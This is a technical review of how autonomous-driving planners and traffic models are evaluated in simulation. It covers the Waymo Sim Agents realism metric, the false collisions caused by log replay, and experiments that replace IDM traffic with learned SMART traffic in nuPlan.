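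This score depends surprisingly little on how road users move, so the IDM's result does not mean that it is almost as realistic as human driving. In another test, Fauth and colleagues used only the first three frames of each recording (three tenths of a second) as the prediction for the whole scene. This scored 0.672, more than the IDM on recorded paths. The average distribution in the table ignores the individual scene and still scores higher than SHRED.

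This task also largely removes the penalty for determinism. Fauth and colleagues generated one future per scene and found that generating 32 futures improved the result only slightly. When the program puts every car in a scene into the same histogram, differences between cars fill the bins that differences between futures would otherwise have to fill.

### A fairer comparison for rule-based traffic

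*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) tested rule-based traffic on the Sim Agents task, which provides the starting positions. Liang converted Waymo's maps into SUMO road networks and used SUMO to generate 32 varied futures per scene. The conversion also had to estimate missing traffic signals, because a recording car mostly captures the lights facing its own approach.

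SUMO scored 0.653 on the 2024 version of the metric, about 0.11 below SMART. This gap is better evidence that learned agents resemble recordings more closely than rule-based agents do, although it reflects SUMO's full set of rules, and SUMO's default car-following model is not the IDM. SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, while the leading learned models have up to 10 million.

Liang also ran the simulations for 60 seconds. The learned models' small errors accumulated, and their cars increasingly left the road, collided or used the wrong lanes. SUMO kept collisions and road departures low. So the ranking after eight seconds may not hold in a longer test.

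### The leaderboard

*TrajTok* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) won the 2025 Sim Agents Challenge with a score of 0.7852, using an improved vocabulary of movements for SMART. In spring 2026, Wizwand's page of published results, *Motion Simulation on Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge 2025*, listed SMART-R1 first with 0.7858. SMART-R1, described in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), adds reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to SMART. The top eleven entries on the page were within 0.0044 of one another.

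At the bottom of the scale, *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) gives 0.3985 for cars that keep their speed and heading. Such cars scored 0.287 in 2023, and the score rose because Waymo changed the metric. For 2024, Waymo's *Sim Agents* page lists smoother estimates of speed and acceleration, rounder vehicle outlines for collision checks, and new bins. The 2025 version added red lights. Scores should therefore be compared only with others from the same year and task.

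### When the recording is wrong

Some errors in the recorded tracks affect the two most heavily weighted features. Cornelisse checked 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data and found that 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road. Because the data show ordinary driving, she considers the collisions almost certainly labelling errors. Fauth and colleagues found that many such collisions came from sensor noise or from pedestrians the software wrongly detected inside vehicles.

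A model can gain points by copying these errors. Fauth and colleagues found that scenes with many pedestrians contained more recorded collisions, so in scenes with more than four pedestrians they made every second one collide with something. This raised SHRED's interaction score from about 0.70 to 0.72 and its overall score from 0.616 to 0.624. The IDM lost points for avoiding collisions, and before this change it had a lower interaction score than cars that kept their speed and heading. Fauth and colleagues conclude that the metric measures how closely scenes match the statistics of the labels, not how realistic they are.

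Cornelisse tested the opposite case, a driver that follows the recorded trajectories exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. The comparison is approximate because the leaderboard uses other scenes, but it shows that the score can drop sharply when a simulation leaves out recorded errors that no real driver made.

Developers now also train models to raise the realism score. *RLFTSim* (2026), for example, uses it as the reward in reinforcement learning. This can make the traffic more like real driving, but the model gets as high a reward for reproducing a labelling error as for reproducing what a driver did.

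The score also misses differences that matter in a safety test. Cornelisse added artificial collisions to recorded trajectories in scenes without labelling errors. One collision in each of the 32 futures reduced the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every step of a single future hardly changed it. Timing within a run doesn't affect the score either. A car that brakes two seconds into a run and one that brakes six seconds in can have the same histogram of speeds, although only the first may stop in time.

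Better driving therefore doesn't always get a higher realism score. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a version of SMART with agents that learned mainly by driving among copies of themselves. SMART had the higher realism score, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often and completed fewer of its trips. *SPACeR* (2025) gives an example in which the recorded car turned into a car park and the simulated car drove straight on. The simulated car stayed on the road but received a low map score because the recorded car had left the road.

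The official score covers only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts collisions, road departures and traffic violations among all moving road users.

### Log replay as the standard of comparison

Log replay cannot be entered in the challenge because it would need the secret recordings. Montali and colleagues could run it themselves, submitting each recording 32 times. It scored 0.722, with the best result for every feature and a distance of zero, and they treat this score as the practical upper limit for other models. The score is below 1 because, as in the speed example, a real car's speed changes over eight seconds, so even its own values are spread over several bins.

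Log replay gets the top score by the metric's definition, so the score is not evidence that replay is realistic. The score also applies only to scenes in which the ego vehicle drives as it did in the log. In the earlier example from Waymo, a replayed car runs into an ego vehicle that has slowed for a pedestrian. The replayed car's speed, acceleration and turning rate still match the recording exactly, so all its motion features would get the best possible score even as it drove through the ego vehicle.

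### Who drives the ego vehicle

Entrants in the Sim Agents Challenge simulate the ego vehicle as well as the traffic around it, and Waymo scores both on how closely they resemble the recording. The rules require separate models for the ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic, so a developer could in principle replace the ego model with new driving software and keep the traffic model.

The score never includes that replacement. Simulated cars that completely ignore the ego vehicle but otherwise imitate the recording well may score highly, because they will rarely hit the entrant's ego vehicle if it also drives much as the recorded one did. Zhang and colleagues, who built ReactSim-Bench to test reactions directly, make the same criticism of benchmarks that predict the ego vehicle and the traffic together.

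Montali and colleagues suggest testing each traffic model with ego software that the entrant does not control. In 2023 they had to check compliance with the competition's rules by reading the entrants' reports. One of the best-scoring entries, MTR+++, did not separate the ego vehicle from the traffic and planned two seconds at a time, so its cars could not respond to anything that happened within those two seconds. Another, CAD, discarded futures that contained collisions and generated replacements. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions caused by the ego vehicle and make its driving look safer than it is.

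## Experiments in which the tested car leaves the recording

To find out how replay affects a test result, researchers have to let the ego vehicle leave its recorded path, run the same scene with replayed cars and with responsive cars, and compare the outcomes. Li and colleagues did this on their AETHER test system and published the results in November 2026.

### The same scenes with replayed and reactive traffic

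The AETHER experiments tested UniAD, VAD, TransFuser and GaussianFusion, four neural networks that plan a path directly from sensor data. A recording holds images only from where the recorded car was, so AETHER builds a three-dimensional model of each street and renders what the cameras would see from the tested car's new position.

The experiment used 55 scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. Each planner drove every scene three times, once from the recorded starting state and twice from a slightly different position, heading and speed. Each episode lasted at most 12 seconds. After four technical failures, 656 episodes remained. Each ran once under log replay and once in AETHER's reactive traffic, where the IDM can brake the recorded cars.

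A collision counted as the planner's fault unless the ego vehicle was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision. Some episodes contain both kinds, so adding the columns would count those episodes twice.

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
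| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Under replay, between 39% and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and 98% of those not-at-fault collisions were rear-end hits. Reactive traffic removed nearly all of the not-at-fault collisions.

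Erratic braking, which might have led human drivers to hit the ego vehicle too, seems to explain few of these collisions. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6% of them. In a typical case, UniAD drove more slowly than the recorded car had, and the replayed follower kept its recorded speed and hit it after 5.75 seconds. In reactive traffic, the same follower braked, and the episode ran to its time limit.

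AETHER's followers brake by the IDM, so they avoid almost every rear-end collision by design, and Li and colleagues have not compared them with real drivers. The nine remaining episodes are therefore not an estimate of how often human drivers would have hit these cars. The number for human drivers is probably still much closer to 9 than to 195, since drivers rarely run into a car that slows gently in front of them.

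These numbers also depend on the planners. They caused collisions in 139 of the 656 reactive episodes, which total at most 2.2 hours of driving. Planners that cause collisions this often could not be used on public roads, and a better planner might produce a very different share of false collisions.

The four planners ranked in the same order under both kinds of traffic, although the differences between adjacent planners were too small to be reliable. A developer could therefore have used replay to pick the best one, but in trying to find out why the planners crashed, would have spent most of the time on collisions that the replayed cars caused.

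### Collisions that the planner caused

The paper's abstract states that replay also undercounts the collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but the evidence for this is weaker. At-fault collisions occurred in 17% of episodes under replay and 21% in reactive traffic. The 95% confidence interval for this 4-point difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no difference. The count was higher in reactive traffic for all four planners, but each planner's own interval also includes zero. The body of the paper accordingly reports no significant change, and the abstract overstates the result.

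The experiment doesn't rule out a serious undercount either. If the true difference were 10 points, replay would miss more than a third of the collisions these planners cause.

Even a real increase would have several possible explanations. An episode normally ends at a collision, so a planner that a replayed car hits after five seconds can't go on to cause a crash at eight. AETHER's reactive mode also adds up to six extra cars where traffic is thin, so the planner has more cars it could hit. Chance also affects the results. When Li and colleagues repeated runs without changing anything, the collision outcome changed in at least 5% of UniAD's episodes and 6% of TransFuser's.

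Image quality is another possible cause. AETHER marks a moment as trustworthy only while the ego vehicle is close enough to its recorded path and heading for the rendered images to be reliable. In reactive traffic, 36% of the at-fault collisions happened outside those limits, where poor images may have caused the planner to crash.

Changes that cancel out also don't show up in the totals. Under replay, a planner may have one crash that a real driver would have prevented and avoid another because a recorded car opens a gap at the right moment. Pedestrians followed their recorded movements in both versions, so the experiment does not measure false collisions with them.

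### Ego paths chosen to cause conflict

ReactSim-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues published in June 2026, tests the traffic instead of the planner. The ego vehicle follows a fixed path that differs from the recorded one, and the benchmark measures whether the other cars cope. A real car must be able to drive the path, and the path must disrupt the recorded traffic in a way that reasonable drivers could handle. Zhang and colleagues found such paths in four steps.

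1. They selected scenes from the nuPlan dataset in which the ego vehicle was likely to interact with others, based on the number of nearby vehicles, their distance and their time-to-collision.
2. They ran Diffusion Planner, a neural network that generates driving paths, 16 times per scene. They withheld its route and increased its randomness, so that it would sometimes choose a different turn or lane from the recorded driver.
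3. A program removed paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible, barely affected other vehicles or ran into stationary or slow ones.
4. People checked the remaining paths and kept one per scene, or dropped the scene if none was suitable.

This produced 2,636 scenes. In 900 the ego vehicle shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes, and in 799 it heads in a different direction. In the other 937 it follows roughly the recorded path but drives faster or slower, or stops.

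When the other cars replayed their recordings, at least one of them collided with the ego vehicle in 83.46% of scenes. Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for paths that conflict with the recorded traffic, so the figure is mainly evidence that the search worked, not an estimate of how often replay fails in general.

A general failure rate would also depend on how often a planner leaves the recording in this way. Let d be the share of ordinary scenes in which it does, and r the rate of false collisions in all other scenes. The overall rate is then roughly

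0.83 × d + r × (1 − d)

If r is close to zero, a planner with d = 2% would have a false collision in about 1.7% of scenes, and one with d = 40% in about 33%. The benchmark gives no value for d. Its ego vehicle also never brakes for a car that is about to hit it, although many planners would.

### Why models that fit the log may react badly

The benchmark's main measure is the average number of cars per scene that are at fault in a collision with the ego vehicle. For example, a car counts if its front hits the ego vehicle, but not if the ego vehicle runs into it from behind. Zhang and colleagues also ran each learned model in the usual way, with the model driving the ego vehicle too, and measured how far the simulated cars strayed from the recording.

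| Traffic model | Average distance from the log | Collisions per scene when the model drives everyone | Collisions per scene when the ego vehicle departs from the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0 m, by definition | – | 0.98 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.01 | 0.14 |

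The best learned models reduced collisions by about 86% compared with replay. They still caused collisions in roughly one in seven scenes, although people had judged the conflicts avoidable.

MTR strayed furthest from the recording but reacted almost as well as the best models. CTG stayed closer to the recording but caused more than four times as many collisions as MTR. Zhang and colleagues give SMART and CATK as a second example, because CATK fitted the recordings slightly better than SMART but reacted slightly worse. However, the collision counts for SMART and CATK differ by only about two cars over all 2,636 scenes, which is too few to support a conclusion.

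A model can fit the log well and still react poorly, because each scene in the log has only one version of the ego vehicle's behaviour. Suppose a recorded car follows the ego vehicle at a steady speed. One model may learn that the car adjusts to the vehicle ahead, and another that it keeps going at the same speed. Both predict the recording equally well, and their predictions differ only when the ego vehicle brakes.

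A model that drives every vehicle has the further advantage of being able to coordinate the ego vehicle with the others. SMART's collisions rose from 0.01 to 0.14 per scene when it no longer controlled the ego vehicle. Part of that rise must come from the new ego paths, which Zhang and colleagues chose to be difficult, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of losing coordination.

In one scene, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than the recorded car did, so the car behind should slow down. With CTG, that car hardly departed from its recording and hit the ego vehicle. With CATK it braked too little, and with TrajTok it slowed in time.

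In the main test, each model made a new plan every half second and could not respond to anything that happened between plans. Planning more often generally reduced collisions, but not for every model, because small errors can build up with each new plan.

*MIXSIM*, an earlier paper by Suo, Wong and colleagues, tested IDM traffic, which ReactSim-Bench did not. In 200 simulated highway scenes, IDM cars followed the original paths while the ego vehicle's driving was changed. When the ego vehicle braked, 2.92% of replayed cars and 2.14% of IDM cars collided. When it drove aggressively, IDM cars collided slightly more often than replayed cars, at 2.23% against 2.01%.

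The IDM cars also had a collision rate of 2.03% when the ego vehicle repeated its original driving, although the original scenes contained no collisions. Most of their crashes therefore had little to do with the ego vehicle's new behaviour. Suo and colleagues blame the fixed paths, which kept the cars from swerving. A learned model that copied single driving steps along the same paths collided more often than replay in both tests, while Suo and colleagues' own model had the lowest rates, at 1.28% and 1.42%. Reactive traffic can thus remove the collisions that replay causes but add others.

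### Errors that replay hides

In an earlier comparison, Bergamini and colleagues (2021) tested a planner trained to imitate human drivers, first under log replay and then among the learned agents of their SimNet simulator. They counted several kinds of error and found mistakes in the second test that had not shown up under replay.

| Error | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Collision from behind | 60 | 2 |
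| Side collision | 4 | 9 |
| Front collision | 2 | 2 |
| Passiveness, such as failing to set off | 32 | 124 |

Bergamini and colleagues then looked at individual failures. In some of the rear-end collisions, the planner had only driven a little more slowly than the recorded car, so the failure was false. In others, the planner had stayed stopped at a green light until a replayed car drove into it. This was a real mistake, but it was misclassified as a collision under replay. In SimNet the car behind waited, so the same mistake counted as passiveness.

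But cases of passiveness rose by 92, more than the 60 rear-end collisions could explain. The researchers found that the planner would not set off at a junction while the cars around it stood still. Drivers at a green light tend to start at about the same time, and the planner had apparently learned to treat the movement of nearby cars as the signal to go. Researchers call this causal confusion. Under replay, the nearby cars always moved off when they had in the recording, so the planner always got that signal.

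The figure of 124 probably overstates how often this would happen on the road. SimNet's cars had learned from recordings in the same way, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that they had the same fault. The cars at a simulated junction could therefore all wait for one another, even though the real drivers had moved off. The planner's weakness was still real, because a car alone at a green light has no neighbours to copy.

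Replay can also hide a planner's merging errors, because a driver who made room for the recorded car makes the same room for the tested car, whatever it does. As an invented example, suppose a driver in the next lane is 10 metres behind the recorded car and brakes at 1 m/s² for four seconds to let it in. The driver falls back 8 metres, which widens the gap to 18 metres. A planner that signals too late or not at all still finds an 18-metre gap in the replay, though on the road the other driver might have kept going and left only 10 metres.

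The opposite error can occur when another car cuts in. *TrajGen* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a recording in which an autonomous car gives way and another vehicle moves in front of it. A newer version of the software speeds up instead, because the car has priority. The replayed vehicle cuts in anyway and the two collide, whereas a real driver would probably have seen the gap closing.

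| In the recording | In the test | Result under replay | Likely result on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A follower keeps its speed | The ego vehicle slows gently | False failure | The follower slows too |
| Another car cuts in after the recorded car gives way | The ego vehicle does not give way | False failure | The other driver waits |
| A driver makes room for the recorded car | The ego vehicle merges without signalling | Possible false pass | The driver may not make room |
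| The neighbouring cars set off at a green light | The ego vehicle waits for them to move | Possible false pass | The ego vehicle may stay put when it is alone |

Researchers have much better evidence about false failures than about false passes, because a false failure leaves a collision that someone can inspect, while nothing visibly goes wrong in a false pass. Bergamini and colleagues discovered that the planner depended on the vehicles around it only because they ran a second kind of traffic and noticed that the results were inconsistent.

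### Testing the defences of replay

Supporters of replay can reply that a short test gives the ego vehicle little time to drift from the recording. How short it has to be depends on the traffic. In the earlier braking example, the replayed follower arrived after about 4.5 seconds. For any gap g and constant braking rate b, the time is

t = √(2g / b)

With the same gap of 20 metres but gentler braking of 1 m/s², the false collision happens after 6.3 seconds, so a five-second test would avoid it. With the same braking and a gap of 5 metres, as in slow city traffic, it happens after 3.2 seconds.

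AETHER's planners also left the recording quickly. Depending on the planner, 35% to 68% of episodes went outside the limits on position and heading, and half of those did so within 2.0 to 3.3 seconds. A test short enough to prevent this would end before most merges were complete and before a planner's small errors could build up.

A more common defence is to ignore collisions that are not the planner's fault. The AETHER results support this to some extent. When Li and colleagues excluded those collisions, the at-fault rate was 17% with replay and 21% with reactive traffic, a difference that could be due to chance. Fault rules also take little extra work, because they need no traffic model.

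Fault rules can still wrongly excuse or blame a planner. In the SimNet experiment, the planner that sat at a green light was hit from behind, so a fault rule would have excused it. A separate measure of progress can catch that error, as long as the run continues after the collision or the planner has already lost enough ground. In the cut-in example, the replayed car does not come from behind, so AETHER's rule would blame the planner. Fault rules also cannot detect a false pass, because there is no collision for which to assign fault.

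Replay stays valid while the ego vehicle keeps close to its recorded trajectory in both place and time. AETHER's limits don't account for time because they are meant to check the rendered images. The ego vehicle was within 3 metres of its recorded path, or 2 metres for VAD, in about 94% of steps, yet replayed cars caused not-at-fault collisions in 30% of replay episodes. An ego vehicle exactly on its recorded path can still be 15 metres behind its recorded position at that moment, and the replayed car following it may occupy the same space.

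ReactSim-Bench has 937 scenes in which only the ego vehicle's timing changes, and they create conflicts in the same way. A tester who wants to rely on the ego vehicle staying close to the recording should therefore compare its position with the recorded car's at the same instant, and set a tighter limit on the distance between them when another car is near. Even then, a planner that stays close to the recording could be relying on a gap or a cue that the recording provides.

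### Training among replayed cars

Developers also use replay to train driving models, and its errors could affect what the models learn. If training penalises every collision, a model can be penalised for slowing down sensibly, because a replayed car behind it won't brake in response. If a gap in traffic opens regardless of what the model does, the model has no incentive to learn how to signal for one.

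Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues measured the effect on traffic models rather than planners in *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*. Their data came from drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits, cut into ten-second scenes. They trained models either to drive every car in a scene or to drive one car while the rest replayed their recordings. In the tests, every model drove all the cars, about 26 per scene.

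The table shows four of the nine training methods compared. All four train the model to stay near the recorded positions. Some add a second network trained to distinguish simulated driving from real driving, and train the model to produce driving that this network classifies as real. Some add a penalty for collisions. The collision columns give the percentage of cars that collided, and the off-road columns give the percentage of time spent outside the motorway lanes.

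| Training method | Collisions, trained on all cars | Collisions, trained among replayed cars | Off road, trained on all cars | Off road, trained among replayed cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.51% | 0.63% | 0.68% | 1.46% |
| Imitation and collision penalty | 0.39% | 0.39% | 2.52% | 0.75% |
| Imitation and second network | 0.35% | 0.44% | 0.36% | 1.12% |
| All three | 0.17% | 1.28% | 2.28% | 2.23% |

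Seven of the nine methods had more collisions after training among replayed cars, one had the same number and one had fewer. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated training runs. The clearest difference is in the last row, where the collision rate was more than seven times as high after training with replay. In the second row, however, the model trained among replayed cars left the road much less often.

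Bitzer and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as a benefit of letting the other cars respond during training, but their experiment can't fully separate that benefit from the effects of two other differences. A model that drives one car per scene gets much less practice than one that drives all of them. The model also drove every car in the test, which therefore resembled only the training in which it drove every car. The experiment did not test the situation a planner faces on the road, where it drives a single car among people who do not share its software.

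## Experiments that replace IDM traffic with learned traffic

How reactive background cars respond to the ego vehicle depends on the traffic model, so a planner that does well among IDM cars may do worse among cars that behave differently. Hagedorn and colleagues tested this in nuPlan by replacing the IDM with SMART, the learned traffic model described earlier, while keeping the planners, scenes and scoring formula the same.

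### The same planners in two kinds of traffic

The experiment covered 13 planners and a replay of the recorded human drive. Two of the planners follow hand-written rules, six are neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers, and four combine a network with rules. The last, CaRL, learned by trial and error in simulation.

Each planner drove 1,090 ordinary scenes (Val14) and 280 harder ones (Test14-hard). To choose the harder scenes, the developers of that set ran PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that won nuPlan's 2023 competition, on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type on which it scored lowest. PDM-Closed uses the IDM to generate 15 possible plans with various target speeds and carries out the one that scores best, as Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues explain in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). It cannot change lanes.

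SMART moves the background cars as follows.

1. Every half second, the program gives the network the current scene and the last second of everyone's movement.
2. For each car, the network assigns a probability to each of 1,024 possible half-second movements.
3. The program picks the most probable one and divides it into steps of a tenth of a second.
4. The cars carry out these steps, and the program runs the network again.

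A SMART car therefore cannot respond to anything the ego vehicle does until the next update, and a car at 15 m/s may travel 7.5 metres before then. An IDM car responds within a tenth of a second. SMART's longer delay may explain some of the difference between the two kinds of traffic.

The table shows scores out of 100 for some of the planners.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary scenes, IDM | Ordinary scenes, SMART | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, SMART |
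|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | replay | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |
| IDM planner | rules | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | hybrid | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| GameFormer | hybrid | 82 | 78 | 70 | 62 |
| PlanTF | imitation | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| CaRL | trial and error | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |

Nearly every score fell. Rule-based planners lost an average of 2.0 points on ordinary scenes and 4.5 on hard ones, hybrids lost 3.25 and 4.75, and imitation-learned planners lost 5.17 and 2.83. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation-learned planners deteriorate in simple scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones.

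The conclusion about rule-based planners is weak because it depends on only two planners. The IDM planner lost 7 points on hard scenes, but PDM-Closed lost only 2, less than it lost on ordinary scenes. Imitation-learned planners also started from lower scores on hard scenes. As a share of their scores with IDM traffic, they lost about 6%, while rule-based planners and hybrids each lost about 7%.

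The nuPlan developers had suspected that an IDM planner would have an unfair advantage among IDM cars. The planner's score on ordinary scenes stayed at 77 with learned traffic, which gives little support to that suspicion, but its drop on hard scenes is consistent with it.

### What an IDM car does not see

An IDM car in nuPlan responds only to the nearest object in its own path, so it doesn't brake for a car moving over from the next lane until that car enters that path.

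Suppose the ego vehicle takes four seconds to move sideways at a steady rate into a lane 3.5 metres away, and both cars are 2 metres wide. The ego vehicle's side enters the other car's path after 1.5 metres, or about 1.7 seconds. If the other car is approaching 3 m/s faster, it closes the gap by about 5 metres before reacting. The IDM then brakes as hard as its equation requires, which can be far harder than a person would brake.

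This can make a planner look better than it is, because the car behind compensates for a badly judged merge. Hagedorn and colleagues also found that IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which planners can exploit by driving aggressively.

The same blindness can make IDM cars uncooperative. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a junction where an IDM car turns along its lane's centre line into the ego vehicle's path. Another, coming from the right, keeps going as though the ego vehicle were not there. A human driver would probably have adjusted the turn or waited. "Passive" therefore fairly describes how IDM cars follow and yield within a lane, but not how they behave where paths cross.

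Hagedorn and colleagues also broke down the scores. Progress along the route fell for 11 of the 13 planners. The at-fault collision measure worsened for all six imitation-learned planners but improved for five others, including CaRL. PDM-Closed's collision measure hardly changed, but its progress fell by 2.8 points. CaRL lost 2.6 points for progress and 3.4 for time-to-collision.

These details affect how to interpret the claim that IDM traffic "overestimates" performance. The imitation-learned planners caused more collisions when driving among SMART-controlled cars, but the two best planners mainly made less progress or drove closer to other cars. A developer who saw only the overall score could mistake slower progress for less safe driving.

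### Scenes in which scores rise

The overall averages do not show the large differences between types of scene. The table shows the change in score, in points, when SMART replaced the IDM on ordinary scenes.

| Scene | IDM planner | PDM-Closed | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner | CaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | +9.2 | +1.8 | +3.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Starting a left turn | +7.7 | −5.5 | +7.5 | −1.5 | −4.7 |
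| Starting a right turn | +3.1 | −0.4 | +11.7 | +7.6 | −7.8 |
| Passing a pick-up area | +12.1 | +1.4 | −7.1 | −4.9 | +0.9 |
| Following a car | +5.0 | −14.1 | −34.6 | −8.0 | −8.2 |
| Standing in traffic | −5.4 | −10.2 | −11.5 | −11.9 | −9.9 |

Ten of the 13 planners scored higher in lane-change scenes when SMART traffic replaced IDM traffic. SMART takes all nearby traffic into account, so its cars can make room for a merging vehicle before it enters their lane. The IDM planner gained the most. When it drives among IDM cars, neither the planner nor the other cars react to a vehicle in the next lane until it is in their way, which leads to hard braking or a collision. SMART cars can react earlier, even though the planner still can't.

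A planner can score low in IDM traffic because of how the other cars behave rather than how it drives. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that many planners interact with other traffic better than their IDM scores suggest.

Scores also fell sharply in some of the simplest scenes, which is harder to explain. Twelve of the 13 planners lost points while standing in traffic, where there is little chance to exploit a passive driver. SMART queues may set off later than the recorded ones did, which would reduce the ego vehicle's progress relative to the human driver's. Small errors in the movement of nearly stationary cars could also disrupt a planner. The published breakdown does not separate these explanations from a real weakness in the planners.

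### Lane changes in dense traffic

Hagedorn and colleagues then used 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to real nuPlan scenes. Ten scenes had light traffic, ten medium and ten dense. Each cell gives the score with IDM cars, then the score with SMART cars.

| Planner | Light | Medium | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 63 → 59 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 53 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
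| DTPP (hybrid) | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanCNN (imitation) | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

CaRL did better among SMART cars than among IDM cars in light and medium traffic, but in dense traffic its score fell from 66 with IDM to 29 with SMART. In one scene, it suddenly changed lanes inside a junction and collided with a SMART car.

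Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that learned planners fail abruptly once a situation differs too much from their training, while rule-based planners get worse gradually. The decline is gradual partly because rule-based planners avoid changing lanes. In dense SMART traffic, the IDM planner, which never leaves its lane to overtake, scores highest at 53. Staying in lane may be safest when there is no gap, but the score does not show that the planner can handle a difficult merge.

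The pattern also has exceptions. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scored higher among SMART cars in dense traffic, and DTPP lost 49 points even though it includes rules.

With ten scenes at each density, one scene can change a planner's score by up to ten points, so four changed outcomes would be enough to explain CaRL's drop. Its IDM scores of 63, 38 and 66 do not consistently rise or fall with traffic density, which suggests that the choice of scenes had a large effect. The results are useful for finding failures to inspect, but ten scenes are too few to measure how much worse CaRL is in dense traffic.

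### Training among one kind of traffic

*CaRL* trains a planner among IDM cars. Its simple reward is based on how much of the route the planner completes, with smaller penalties for faults such as speeding, and a collision ends the run. If the planner merges carelessly and an IDM car brakes hard enough to prevent a collision, the planner can continue and collect more reward. It may therefore learn to drive as if other drivers always make room.

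Hagedorn and colleagues interpret CaRL's fall in dense traffic as a sign that it depends on the traffic it trained with. The experiment can't confirm this, because PlanCNN and GC-PGP, which learned by imitating recordings, also failed, each dropping from 61 to 0. CaRL also kept the highest score on ordinary and hard scenes after the switch to SMART. A better test would compare CaRL with a second copy trained among SMART cars. Hagedorn and colleagues propose such training as a next step.

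Distelzweig and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on one kind of traffic causes problems. They trained a planner, called PPO after its learning method, by letting it drive every car in a scene. After up to 100 billion driving steps of training, it caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among IDM cars and did not fall steadily with more training. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, did not solve the problem.

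The planner also scored higher overall among its own copies than among IDM cars, at 59 against 45 in difficult scenes. But all five planners in the study scored 20% to 36% higher among these copies, so the copies may be easier to drive among. The tenfold difference in collisions is stronger evidence of overfitting, meaning that the planner learned the habits of particular drivers and could not apply what it learned to others.

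Varying the traffic during training can help. Distelzweig and colleagues cite GigaFlow, which gives simulated drivers different priorities so that a planner encounters many driving styles. GigaFlow's training took ten days and 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving.

### How far the ranking changes

Planner rankings change little when SMART replaces the IDM in the tables of Hagedorn and colleagues, who nevertheless say that IDM traffic distorts those rankings. Of the 78 pairs formed by 13 planners, only one swaps places on ordinary scenes. PDM-Open, an imitation-learned planner, moves from one point behind GC-PGP to three points ahead. Two pairs swap on hard scenes, where Diffusion Planner overtakes GameFormer and PlanTF overtakes the IDM planner. Other pairs move into or out of a tie.

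The two top-scoring planners, CaRL and PDM-Closed, tie at 93 in IDM traffic, and CaRL leads by 90 to 89 in SMART traffic. A one-point lead is weak evidence that CaRL is better. *CaRL* reports 90.6 for its planner in Val14's IDM traffic, where Hagedorn and colleagues measured 93, so differences in set-up between laboratories can change scores by more than one point. CaRL has a clearer lead of eight points on hard scenes in SMART traffic, but it already led by nine points on those scenes in IDM traffic.

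Distelzweig and colleagues ran a second comparison on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's data and another 1,000 with many interactions, such as merges, crossing paths and short times to collision. A planner scores zero unless it reaches its destination without leaving the road or causing a collision. The table includes SMART used as a planner, and a combined planner that uses PPO when PDM-Closed finds no acceptable plan.

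| Planner | Interactive scenes, IDM | Interactive scenes, SMART | Random scenes, IDM | Random scenes, SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM planner | 15.1 | 15.7 | 55.4 | 52.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 24.1 | 30.4 | 63.9 | 61.1 |
| SMART | 28.1 | 36.8 | 48.1 | 46.6 |
| PPO | 45.1 | 47.2 | 58.1 | 56.8 |
| PDM-Closed with PPO | 57.1 | 62.9 | 69.1 | 68.2 |

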